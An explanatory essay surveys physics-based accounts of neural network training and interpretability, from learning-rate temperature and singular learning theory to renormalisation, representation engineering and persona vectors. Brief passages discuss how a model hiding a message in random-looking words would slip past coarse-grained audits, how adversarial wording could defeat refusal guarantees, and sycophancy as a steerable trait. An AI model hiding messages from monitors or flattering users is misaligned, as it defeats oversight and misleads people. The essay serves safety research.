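If we know a law only from measurement, we can't tell where it will stop holding. Boyle's law became more trustworthy once Maxwell and Boltzmann could derive it from the motion of molecules, because the derivation also showed which gases it would not fit, such as dense ones whose molecules attract one another. Several groups of researchers hope to derive the laws of neural network training from microscopic structure too, and most of them use free energy, the main tool physicists use for such derivations.

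At a fixed temperature T, a physical system settles into the state with the lowest free energy, F = U − TS, where U is its energy and S its entropy. Ice has less energy than water because its molecules hold one another in a crystal, but water has more entropy because its molecules can arrange themselves in more ways. Entropy counts for more as T rises, so ice has the lower free energy below 0 °C and water has the lower free energy above it. The rule comes from counting microstates. At equilibrium, the probability of a microstate with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), with T measured in units of energy, so a state with very many microstates can be more likely than one with a few microstates of lower energy.

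To apply this to a network, researchers need counterparts for energy, temperature and the number of microstates. The loss again serves as the energy.

### The temperature of training

Gradient descent on small batches of data never quite settles, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½ax², where a is the curvature, and that each gradient contains random noise of typical size σ. One step with learning rate η turns a spread of v in the squared distance from the minimum into (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ². The spread stops changing when the two are equal, which for small steps happens at v = ησ²/2a. The average excess loss, ½av, is then

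ησ²/4

The curvature a cancels out, so the average excess loss is the same in steep and shallow directions, even though the weight stays closer to the minimum in steep ones. Physicists call this equipartition. At equilibrium, every vibrating part has an average potential energy of ½T, however stiff its spring. The matching temperature for training is therefore ησ²/2. Doubling the batch size halves σ², so the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. This agrees with the finding that doubling both barely changes plain gradient descent.

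Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a language model in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They picture the loss as a river valley. The weights move slowly along the river while bouncing between the steep sides, and each steep direction adds the same amount of excess loss. The final loss should then increase linearly with the final learning rate.

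Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps. The learning rate stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000 steps and fell over the last 1,000 to a final value η that differed between runs. The final loss was 3.145 + 110η for all but the smallest values of η, so a run that ended at 0.0004 had a final loss 0.022 higher than one that ended at 0.0002. They calculated from the slope and the measured noise that about 5 million directions were steep, or 4% of the number of weights. This calculation assumes that the theory is correct, so its result cannot test the theory.

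The straight line fails when the final learning rate is very small. Loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that. The learning rate sets both the temperature and the step size, so weights that cool too quickly don't have time to reach the new equilibrium. Liu and colleagues calculated that the fastest way to cool their simplified valley is to halve the learning rate at once and then reduce it roughly in inverse proportion to time. In a real network, the steep directions differ in curvature, so each would need its own schedule.

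If the valley varies in width, the bouncing also pushes the weights towards the wider parts, as it does at the edge of stability. Liu and colleagues call this an entropic force. Without it, doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps should take the weights to the same point along the river. They compared learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, and the losses nearly matched, so the force was weak, at least in the early training that they were able to study. They leave out momentum and weight decay, which most developers use, and treat the river as straight. Their counterparts to the first and second laws of thermodynamics are looser than the result about temperature, and mostly restate properties of the simplified valley.

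### Weights that obey the ideal gas law

A gas also has a pressure and a volume. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, found counterparts for both in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the activations to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by ten doesn't change its output. If this is true of all the weights, the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector, not on its length r.

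Two processes change the length. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces r² by about 2ηcr² if its strength is c. The gradient always points at right angles to the list of weights, since changing the length does not change the loss. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles makes the list longer, and the noise adds about η²(d − 1)σ²/r² to r², where d is the number of weights and σ² is now the noise variance for weights of length 1. When the two processes balance,

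c × r²/2 = (d − 1)/2 × ησ²/2r²

This is the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with the following counterparts.

| Gas | Network |
|---|---|
| Pressure p | Strength of weight decay, c |
| Volume V | Half the squared length of the weights, r²/2 |
| Temperature T | Noise times effective learning rate, ησ²/2r² |
| Constant R | Half the number of weights, less one half |

A real gas obeys the ideal gas law because its molecules hardly affect one another. Weights affect one another strongly, so the law must hold here for a different reason: a symmetry makes the loss independent of the weight vector's length. Pressure and temperature are also controlled differently. Doubling the weight decay at a fixed learning rate doubles the pressure but also raises the temperature by about 41%, so the length falls by only 16%.

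Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a slimmed-down image classifier with 43,692 weights for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The measured lengths closely followed the law. Because the law follows directly from the update rule, they regarded this as a sanity check. For a harder test, they used the Maxwell relations, which connect how entropy responds to one control with how volume responds to another. They estimated the entropy of the weights from the distances between 1,000 snapshots taken late in training. When they varied the learning rate and weight decay, the entropy changed as predicted, to within about 3%.

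This result is less striking than it sounds. The estimates were noisy, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to them before comparing. Most of the predicted change also follows from the law for the length of the weight vector. A longer weight vector has more room to vary, and this alone gives the required number, as long as the spread of directions depends only on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. The experiment does support that condition, which isn't evident from the update rule.

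The match with an ideal gas fails in several places. The theory treats σ² as a constant, but it varied with the settings, and with strong weight decay the temperature sometimes fell as the learning rate rose. At large learning rates the weight vector was longer than predicted. Noise in a real network is stronger in some directions than in others, so the training loss no longer plays the part of energy. An unknown function replaces it, and no general formula for that function exists. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could therefore check that training minimised a free energy in simulations with uniform noise, but not in the real network. Their main results cover plain gradient descent in fully scale-invariant networks, and most large models satisfy neither condition.

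### Counting the weights that work

These two accounts describe how weights fluctuate around a solution, but not which solution training will find. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, addresses that question for an idealised Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a probability for each setting, called the prior, and each training example multiplies a setting's probability by the probability that setting gave the example. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss. This has the same form as the physicists' rule for microstates, with nL as the energy and a temperature of 1.

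Classical statistics assumes that a single setting of the weights fits the data best and that any small change makes the fit measurably worse. Neural networks violate this assumption, which makes them singular models. Two units can trade places without changing the outputs, and the two-weight network f(x) = abx depends only on the product ab. Hoogland adds the example of a dead neuron, whose input never rises high enough to switch it on. It always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the network's outputs.

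Singular learning theory measures this freedom by volume. Take all the settings whose loss is within ε of the best, and let ε shrink.

- With one weight and a loss of w², they form an interval whose length is proportional to ε^½.
- With two weights and a loss of u² + v², they form a disc whose area is proportional to ε.
- With two weights and a loss of (u + v)², they form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^½, because only the sum matters.
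- With one weight and a loss of w⁴, they form an interval whose length is proportional to ε^¼.

In general the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is ½ in the first and third examples, 1 in the second and ¼ in the last. If the data determined all d weights, λ would be d/2, but in a singular model it can be far smaller. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) also interprets λ as a number of bits. Halving the tolerated excess loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits.

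Sharpness varies widely among settings of the two-weight network that compute the same function, but the coefficient λ is the same for all of them. When the network has to multiply by 2, the good settings form a thin strip around the curve ab = 2, so λ is ½ at every point on the curve.

The free energy follows from a short argument. With n examples, the learner cannot tell apart two settings whose average losses differ by much less than 1/n, because nL then differs by less than 1. The total probability of the settings around a solution is therefore about e^(−nL) times the volume within 1/n of its loss, which is proportional to n^−λ. Taking minus the logarithm gives

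F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy, F. The loss term in F grows in proportion to the amount of data and the complexity term grows much more slowly, so with little data a simple solution can have a lower F than a more accurate one.

Suppose solution U has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 10, while solution V has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. V is more accurate, but the weights that achieve it occupy a much smaller volume. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 log n, at about 42,600 examples.

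| Examples | Free energy of U | Free energy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 |
| 42,600 | 4,793 | 4,793 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. With 10% less data than at the crossing, the odds favour U by about 10¹⁷ to one, and with 10% more they favour V by about as much. This is a phase transition with the amount of data as the control quantity. The loss, which drops from 0.11 to 0.10, can serve as the order parameter. The formula leaves out smaller terms that depend on the prior and on finer geometry. If these differed by 10 between the two solutions, the crossing would move by about 1,100 examples.

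The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner's loss on new data of the same kind exceeds the best achievable by about λ/n, whereas the classical formula gives d/2n. For a network with a million weights and 42,600 examples, the classical formula gives an absurd 11.7, while the new one gives 0.0012 if λ = 50. Hoogland compares this to the discovery of entropy, since a hidden quantity explains what the visible one could not. In his account, the deeper explanation is that networks learn algorithms, and a simple algorithm leaves more of the weights free.

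### Measuring the coefficient during training

Researchers cannot directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, so they use the equipartition result in reverse. They start from the trained weights, add artificial noise to gradient descent at a chosen temperature T, and use a weak spring to keep the weights nearby. Each fully constrained direction then adds ½T to the average loss, a direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power adds ¼T, and a free direction adds nothing. Dividing the average rise in loss by T therefore estimates the learning coefficient λ, which in physical terms is a heat capacity.

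Developmental interpretability uses such measurements to study how a network changes during training. In a paper published in 2025, Hoogland, George Wang and four colleagues tracked the coefficient in a language model with 3 million weights and divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. In successive stages the model learned which word tends to follow which, then common short phrases, and then the two parts of the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, a head in the first layer records which token came before each token, and a head in the second layer uses this to find the earlier "the" and predict "cat". The match between the stages and what the model learned is encouraging, but the model was small and Hoogland and colleagues already knew how to test for its circuits.

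Teams have since applied the method to models with up to 9 billion weights, but they had no independently identified circuit to check it against. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, identified one in Pythia-1B, an open model with snapshots from 154 points in training. The circuit chooses the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They switched off the model's 144 components one at a time, ran further tests, and identified 26 that carry out the task. Deleting the signals that record which brackets are still open cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while deleting random signals of the same size left it at about 60%.

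Ji and colleagues then compared the importance of each component with the geometry of the loss around its weights. At the end of training, the components' estimated learning coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their importance in the switching-off tests. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was 0.50 when they compared the same curvature with the importance of a typical component, so most of the agreement reflects a trend shared by the whole model.

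The number of tightly constrained directions, which is closest in meaning to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. Among the 26 components in the circuit, however, its correlation with changes in importance was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a component in a circuit grows by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which does not change the count. They also found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its usual size and altered the model's predictions, so the estimates partly described networks that behaved differently from the one under study. The study covers one model and one artificial task, but it is the only check on a large model against a circuit found by other means. It gives limited support to the idea that the learning coefficient can show when a circuit forms.

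### From data to structure to behaviour

Hoogland wants such measurements for more than monitoring. He argues that training data determine a model's internal structure, which determines its behaviour, so aligning a model means choosing its data well. As evidence, he points out that one architecture trained on two datasets gives two very different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. He adds that the usual methods of making a model safe are ordinary training methods with different data. Training a model to predict internet text gives it capabilities, and training it in the same way on examples of helpful answers is called safety training.

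Each link in the chain can fail. Two models can reach the same loss in different ways, and models that behave the same in tests may behave differently later. Hoogland's proposed remedy relies on structural Bayesianism, the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss around a trained network reflects the algorithms it has learned. If this is true, researchers could work back from the geometry to the algorithms, and perhaps from there to the data that produced them.

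The susceptibility, a quantity from physics, can connect a network's data to its structure. A weak magnetic field slightly magnetises a piece of iron, and the susceptibility is the magnetisation gained per unit of field. In a network, the observed quantity might be the average rise in loss when the weights of a single attention head vary and the others stay fixed. The field corresponds to a slight increase in the weight given to one token in one context in the training data.

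Nobody has to retrain the network to measure this response. In the notation of Wang and Murfet, it is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in loss caused by the head's wandering weights, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token and L is the loss on all the data. The covariance runs over sampled weight settings near the trained one. If the token's loss tends to be high in the same samples as φ, then more copies of the token would make those samples less probable, and the average of φ would fall. Physicists use the same reasoning to predict how a material will respond to a push from its fluctuations when nobody is pushing it.

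In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the 3-million-weight language model, which has 16 attention heads. They arranged the results in a table with a row for each head and a column for each token in its context, and extracted the strongest patterns across heads and tokens. According to Hoogland, the first pattern was fairly uniform and not very interesting. The second separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest, and the tokens that matched it were mostly repeats. In a scientific abstract, for instance, an enzyme's name stood out only from its second appearance onward. The third distinguished heads within the induction circuit from one another and picked out heads that handle common phrases.

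The correspondence is less exact than this suggests. Wang and Murfet note that the second pattern in the data is a contrast between repeated text and the endings of words, and that the pattern in the weights is a contrast between the induction circuit and the rest of the model. Researchers also already knew the answer in this case. Later work clustered tokens by their susceptibilities in a model with 14 million weights, and about half the clusters matched features that interpretability researchers had extracted from a model with 70 million weights.

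### Choosing the data

Wang and Murfet's patterning method looks for data that would produce a desired structure. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the observed quantities by χ dh. Inverting this relation gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in those quantities.

They first targeted the induction circuit. They trained 16 new copies of the small model, giving the tokens most closely tied to the circuit zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in training. At zero weight, the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With extra weight they formed sooner, and the models trained at four times the normal weight often had three induction heads instead of one or two. A model can be expected to learn less about repetition when repeated text does not count, so the theory's contribution was to identify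 the relevant tokens from measurements on a trained model.

In a second, harder test, Wang and Murfet trained small models to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data also fitted a simpler rule perfectly, that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. It contained no strings such as "))((", which satisfy the simpler rule but are not correctly nested, so researchers could find out which rule a model had learned only by testing it on such strings.

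Free energy suggests a way to choose between the two rules, because when two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise the coefficient of one rule more than the other, and then generated more examples like them. Both rules give the same answer on every added string. They trained 100 models on the original data and 100 on each of two modified datasets, then tested them on the missing strings, where the nested rule scores 100% and the equal-count rule scores 0%.

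| Training data | Average score on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

The "almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. They raised the coefficient of the nested rule and left the other almost unchanged, as Wang and Murfet had predicted, and all 100 models learned the equal-count rule. Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" strings to raise the coefficient of the equal-count rule. Instead both coefficients fell, but the nested rule's fell further, so the models still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of small changes. Even in a problem with two known answers, the method worked partly for a reason they hadn't predicted, so it needs much more testing before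 anyone relies on it to shape a model's values.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) move towards systems that developers use by studying a reward model, a network that scores answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. Such a model may learn to give long answers high scores whether or not they are good. They measure the model's susceptibilities to diagnose such a bias, then reweight its training examples and retrain it. As in the earlier experiments, someone must first know which bias to look for.

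### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

Watanabe's theorems concern a learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows one path from a random start. For U and V, the formula gives the number of training examples at which V becomes more probable than U, but it has no variable for training steps. A network trained on 100,000 examples from the beginning might stay near U for a long time, or never visit it.

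Researchers who use the theory acknowledge the problem. Hoogland says that treating gradient descent as a Bayesian learner leaves a gap, and that the approach is to test predictions from the idealised case on real networks. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, and its connection with the stages seen in ordinary training as a conjecture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason in advance to expect such training methods to prefer singular solutions. It notes that Watanabe's results concern what happens as the amount of data grows, whereas developers take small steps on a fixed dataset. It adds that networks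 whose activation functions have sharp corners, as many do, would need a separate theory.

One reply is that gradient descent and Bayesian learning are closer than they seem. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are hard to reach. They find that, with reasonable settings, the weights end up distributed locally like those of a Bayesian learner at a different temperature, after adjusting for which regions training can reach. This adjustment matters a great deal because the choice between U and V may depend on whether there is an easy path from one to the other. The uneven noise that Huang and Deng warn about may also keep training from reaching an equilibrium at all.

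Another reply is to claim less for the theory. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each point in training as its own small Bayesian model. The learning coefficient and the susceptibilities then measure a network that already exists, regardless of how training reached it. This makes the measurements easier to defend, but the theory no longer predicts which solution training will reach, and patterning depends on that prediction.

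Wang and Murfet offer their own experiments as evidence for the stronger claim, since they trained their models by gradient descent and the results moved in the predicted direction. But their results on the original data are evidence against it. If two rules fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples favours the simpler rule by about 10,000 to one. If gradient descent behaved this way, nearly every model should learn the same rule. The models trained on the original data split between the two rules, although they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples.

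## Coarser descriptions of a trained network

The laws of training describe how a network develops, but deciding whether a finished model is safe requires a description of the model itself. Researchers can learn almost nothing from its loss about whether it lies. A complete list of its circuits would be too long to read, even if anyone could produce one. Several groups therefore want a description with more detail than the loss but far less than the weights. Some hope to get one by discarding detail step by step, as physicists do. Others start from a behaviour such as honesty and look for signs of it in the activations.

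### What makes a macroscopic variable good

Coarse-graining a system by discarding detail at random produces mostly useless variables. People can predict the future of a good macroscopic variable from its present value, without the discarded detail. They can also change it easily and measure it. The temperature of a gas meets all three conditions, since engineers can calculate how a given amount of heat will change it, raise it with a flame and read it from a thermometer.

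Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give the condition about prediction an exact form. They call a macroscopic variable informationally closed if knowing the full microstate would not improve the best forecast of the variable beyond what its own past already allows. In symbols,

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where X is the microstate, Z is the macroscopic variable and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

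One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. Suppose it has four molecules, and at each step one of them, picked at random, has a 50% probability of moving to the other chamber. If the left chamber holds three molecules, the number there falls to two with probability 3/8 and rises to four with probability 1/8, whichever three they are. The number of molecules on the left is therefore closed. Suppose instead that an observer records only whether the left chamber holds at least three. If it holds exactly three, the answer changes to "no" at the next step with probability 3/8, but if it holds four, the answer cannot change at that step. This variable is not closed, because its next value depends on whether the chamber holds three molecules or four, which the variable does not record.

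The number is closed only because the molecules are alike. If one molecule moved half as readily as the others, the probability of the number falling from three to two would be 3/8 with the slow molecule on the right and 5/16 with it on the left. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows that symmetries of this kind guarantee closed variables. The weights of a trained network have far fewer such symmetries than the molecules of a gas.

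Rosas and colleagues define two further kinds of closure. A variable is causally closed if setting its present value is enough to control its future. For example, changing how many molecules the left chamber holds now is enough to change how many it will hold later, without choosing which ones. They prove that causal and informational closure always occur together, although the causal interpretation is secure only if the microscopic description is complete. People who have a network's weights can meet that condition, but most scientists cannot meet it for the systems they study.

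If we group together all the histories that lead to the same forecast, we get the smallest machine that can predict a process. A macroscopic level is computationally closed if we can build its machine by merging states of the microscopic one, so that the large-scale theory is a simplified version of the small-scale theory. Informational closure implies computational closure when the macroscopic variable depends only on the current microstate, but the reverse does not hold. Rosas and colleagues compare closed levels to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on a and b and not on the individual electrons in the chip.

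Closure can greatly reduce computation. Suppose an observer gets a noisy reading of each molecule's position and wants to keep updating the probability of every possible arrangement. Rosas calculates that a single update would take a supercomputer about fourteen days with 40 molecules and about forty thousand years with 50. Tracking only the number of molecules in one chamber takes a few femtoseconds. The estimate is somewhat less informative, because it uses only the total of the readings.

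He also finds closed variables in a small neural network, a Hopfield network of 400 units that stores the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection, 24 pictures in all. Measuring the similarity between the network's current state and each picture gives 24 numbers, which are enough to predict how those numbers will change, whatever the states of the individual units. Coarser variables, such as the evidence for each letter regardless of its orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. But a simple formula sets the weights of a Hopfield network from pictures that people have chosen, whereas nobody has a list of what a language model has stored.

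Since a finished language model's weights stay fixed, its "future" means either the rest of a conversation or its behaviour after further training. Exact closure is unlikely in either case. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats closure as a matter of degree. A usable coarse description must approximately reproduce its own dynamics, and its states must be good substitutes for the microscopic states they summarise.

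Closure alone does not make a variable useful, because a quantity that never changes is perfectly closed. People also have to be able to change the variable. Rosas and colleagues point out that changing the momentum of one molecule in a glass of water is almost impossible, but warming the whole glass is easy.

### Renormalisation along a chain of magnets

Physicists find coarse descriptions systematically by renormalisation, which coarse-grains a system step by step and tracks which details still matter. A simple example is a row of tiny magnets, called spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement contains a factor e^(Kss′) for each neighbouring pair s and s′, so neighbours tend to agree. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature.

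To coarse-grain the chain, we remove every second spin by adding up the probabilities of its two possible directions. If the spins on either side of it agree, the sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), and if they disagree it is 2. For K = 1 these are 7.52 and 2, so the outer spins are 3.76 times as likely to agree as to disagree. A direct coupling K′ between them would give a ratio of e^(2K′), so K′ is half the logarithm of 3.76, or 0.66. The general rule is

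tanh K′ = tanh² K

The remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling. Repeating the step takes K from 0.66 to 0.35, then to 0.11 and 0.013. At any temperature above absolute zero, the coupling also shrinks toward zero, so widely separated spins are practically independent. Someone who studies the chain at a large scale can ignore the interaction and calculate the resulting error.

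A weak magnetic field that pushes every spin upwards grows instead, because each surviving spin takes over part of the push on the spins that were next to it. With K = 1, the field nearly doubles in the first step and reaches about six times its original strength after three. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. A field too weak to notice in a single spin can therefore determine how the whole chain behaves, while a strong interaction between neighbours may not matter.

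### Guarantees about discarded detail

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues want to treat networks in a similar way (*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, 2026). They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, but they are optimistic because networks learn structure at several scales. A language model, for example, tracks the topic and the speaker over long stretches of text, and grammar over short ones. Greenspan had earlier endorsed the view that one can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision (*Is AI Physical?*).

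Some coarse-graining is done by the network itself, and some is imposed by researchers. Image generators are the clearest example of the first kind. They are trained to remove noise from pictures, and noise destroys fine textures before it destroys the overall composition, so the noise level acts as a scale. Researchers impose a scale when they use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits activations into features. A small autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists, which a larger one splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A good tool would stop splitting features at about the point where the network itself stops making distinctions.

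Greenspan and colleagues envision a method that would start from a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and an observable with a tolerance for error. The observable is a quantity someone wants to predict, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observable, and a limit on how much the discarded features could change it. A feature's relevance therefore depends on the observable, so a feature that detects rhymes may be essential for predicting how well a model writes limericks but irrelevant for predicting how well it does arithmetic.

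A coarse description could give a guarantee about an observable if there were separation of scales, meaning that no change in the discarded features could move the observable by more than a known amount. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above zero, and a coarse description with 50 features gives a dangerous request a score of 3. If the description leaves out 1,000 features that can each shift the score by up to 0.002, together they can shift it by at most 2, so the model will refuse regardless. An auditor would still have to check the 50 features for every kind of dangerous request, but that is much less work than checking 1,050.

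If each discarded feature could shift the score by 0.01, the guarantee would fail, because together they could shift it by 10. Random, independent shifts of that size would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, so a refusal would still be almost certain for a request worded in an ordinary way. But someone who chose the wording deliberately might find a request that made the shifts add up. Despite their paper's title, Greenspan and colleagues think researchers can reasonably achieve only a probabilistic limit, and describe a strict one as the ideal.

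This programme's theory is firmest for very wide networks that learn lazily. A fixed function called a kernel, which measures how similarly such a network treats two inputs, determines what the network learns. Theorists can break the kernel into components, rank them by how fast the network learns them, and cut off the list at a chosen point. But lazy networks do not learn the features that an auditor wants to know about.

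Greenspan and colleagues propose building a toy model whose true hierarchy of features is known in advance, and then a general tool for extracting such hierarchies from real models. They leave both for future work, and expect a rigorous separation of scales to hold at first only in toy models and under restricted conditions. They warn that a coarse-graining scheme might follow the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place or misjudge which features matter. Physicists also know of "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect the large-scale result. A model that hid a message in apparently random words would cause a similar problem, because a coarse description discards detail that looks random.

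### What could play the part of distance

In the chain of spins, distance is the number of places between two spins, and each spin affects only its neighbours. Distance in a text is a poorer guide to which words affect each other. Removing every second word from "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" leaves "Do mix with". Averaging over the possible missing words would not recover the warning, because "not" reverses the meaning and can't be inferred from the words around it. A language model's attention heads also let distant tokens interact strongly.

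Greenspan and colleagues consider several ways to define which inputs are close and the scale along which to coarse-grain. Two inputs could count as close if their pixels or tokens are neighbours, if they are linked in a graph of how language is organised, or if the network's kernel assigns them a high similarity. The scale could be the noise level, the length of a stretch of text or the rank of a kernel component. They rule out settings such as width and learning rate, which affect what a network learns but do not order its features from fine to coarse. They suspect that the natural scale, if there is a single one, combines several of the candidates. With a bad choice, everything in the coarse description would interact with everything else, and the description would be no simpler than the original.

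An easy way to get a coarser description is to discard the directions in the activations that vary least, but this can remove rare features that matter. Suppose one feature has the value 10 on one prompt in a million and zero otherwise, while another typically fluctuates by 0.1 on every prompt. Their variances are about 0.0001 and 0.01, so the method would discard the rare feature first, even if it switched on some dangerous behaviour. Ranking features by their effect on an observable would be safer, provided that the observable covers that behaviour.

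### Starting from behaviour

Representation engineering avoids the problem of distance by starting from a concept that people already understand. In *Representation Engineering*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) compare a model's activations on prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest. They then find the direction in activation space that best accounts for the differences. They can use this direction to measure honesty, and adding it to the activations makes the model's answers more honest. They call this approach top-down because it treats patterns across many units as basic, without first working out what each unit does.

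Dan Hendrycks, one of Zou's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott defended this approach in a 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast storms by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a person's decisions neuron by neuron. A model that fills a terabyte, they add, may have no mechanistic explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also cite the field's track record, including Google DeepMind's announcement in March 2025 that its interpretability team would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. They conclude that researchers should start with the higher-level properties of models and look at mechanisms later, if at all.

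The comparison with weather supports coarse descriptions, but the top-down approach lacks the equations that forecasters have. Forecasters can ignore molecules because their equations for the flow of air are nearly closed, and physicists can derive those equations from the mechanics of the molecules. Nobody has an equation for how honesty changes over a conversation. Researchers can use a direction in the activations to measure or change something, but they must still test whether it predicts anything else.

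The parts of a network also differ more in importance than the parts of the atmosphere do. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, destroyed its ability to write coherent text. Most weights matter far less, or training would hardly work. But a theory that assumes many weak, interchangeable interactions would not lead anyone to look for such a weight.

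The argument from length is also weaker than it seems. An auditor usually needs to explain one behaviour, such as why a model refuses some requests and not others, and that explanation could be short even though a terabyte of weights may well have no short explanation as a whole. The top-down method shares a limitation with patterning, since researchers cannot write contrasting prompts for a harmful tendency that nobody has thought of.

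The two camps overlap, since many interpretability researchers use directions of this kind themselves. DeepMind's team had found that a simple direction trained on labelled examples was better than a sparse autoencoder at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott have good reason to say that useful work can start before anyone understands the mechanism, as it did with steam engines. Whether that work can be completed without such an understanding depends on how good the macroscopic variables turn out to be.

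### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are a good test case because many groups have measured them. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and use a second model to check that the answers differ as intended. The persona vector v is the average activation in the answers that show the trait minus the average in those that do not. If the averages in a layer with two units were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). Steering adds αv to the layer's activations while the model writes, where α sets the strength. Subtracting the vector should weaken the trait.

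Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted the vectors with only 100 prompts per trait and found that they survive large changes in the weights. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from its training, usable vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished model, which had since been trained further to act as an assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, but this is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. Traits developed at different rates, and a vector for humour barely worked even at the end.

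Control is less consistent across traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores rise steadily as α increases. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models and had a model score each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points at full steering strength. By that standard, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others, including all nine that concern carrying out tasks, were already strong and had little room to rise. The largest gains were in traits such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues therefore see persona vectors more as a way to describe a model's default traits than as a way to adjust them.

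Steering can also fail on individual prompts, or push the model the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this mainly to inconsistent directions among the differences between pairs of activations that are averaged to make the vector. Steering usually works if these differences point in similar directions, but if they scatter, the average represents none of them well. Researchers can calculate how well the differences agree before steering, which gives them some warning of which vectors may be unreliable.

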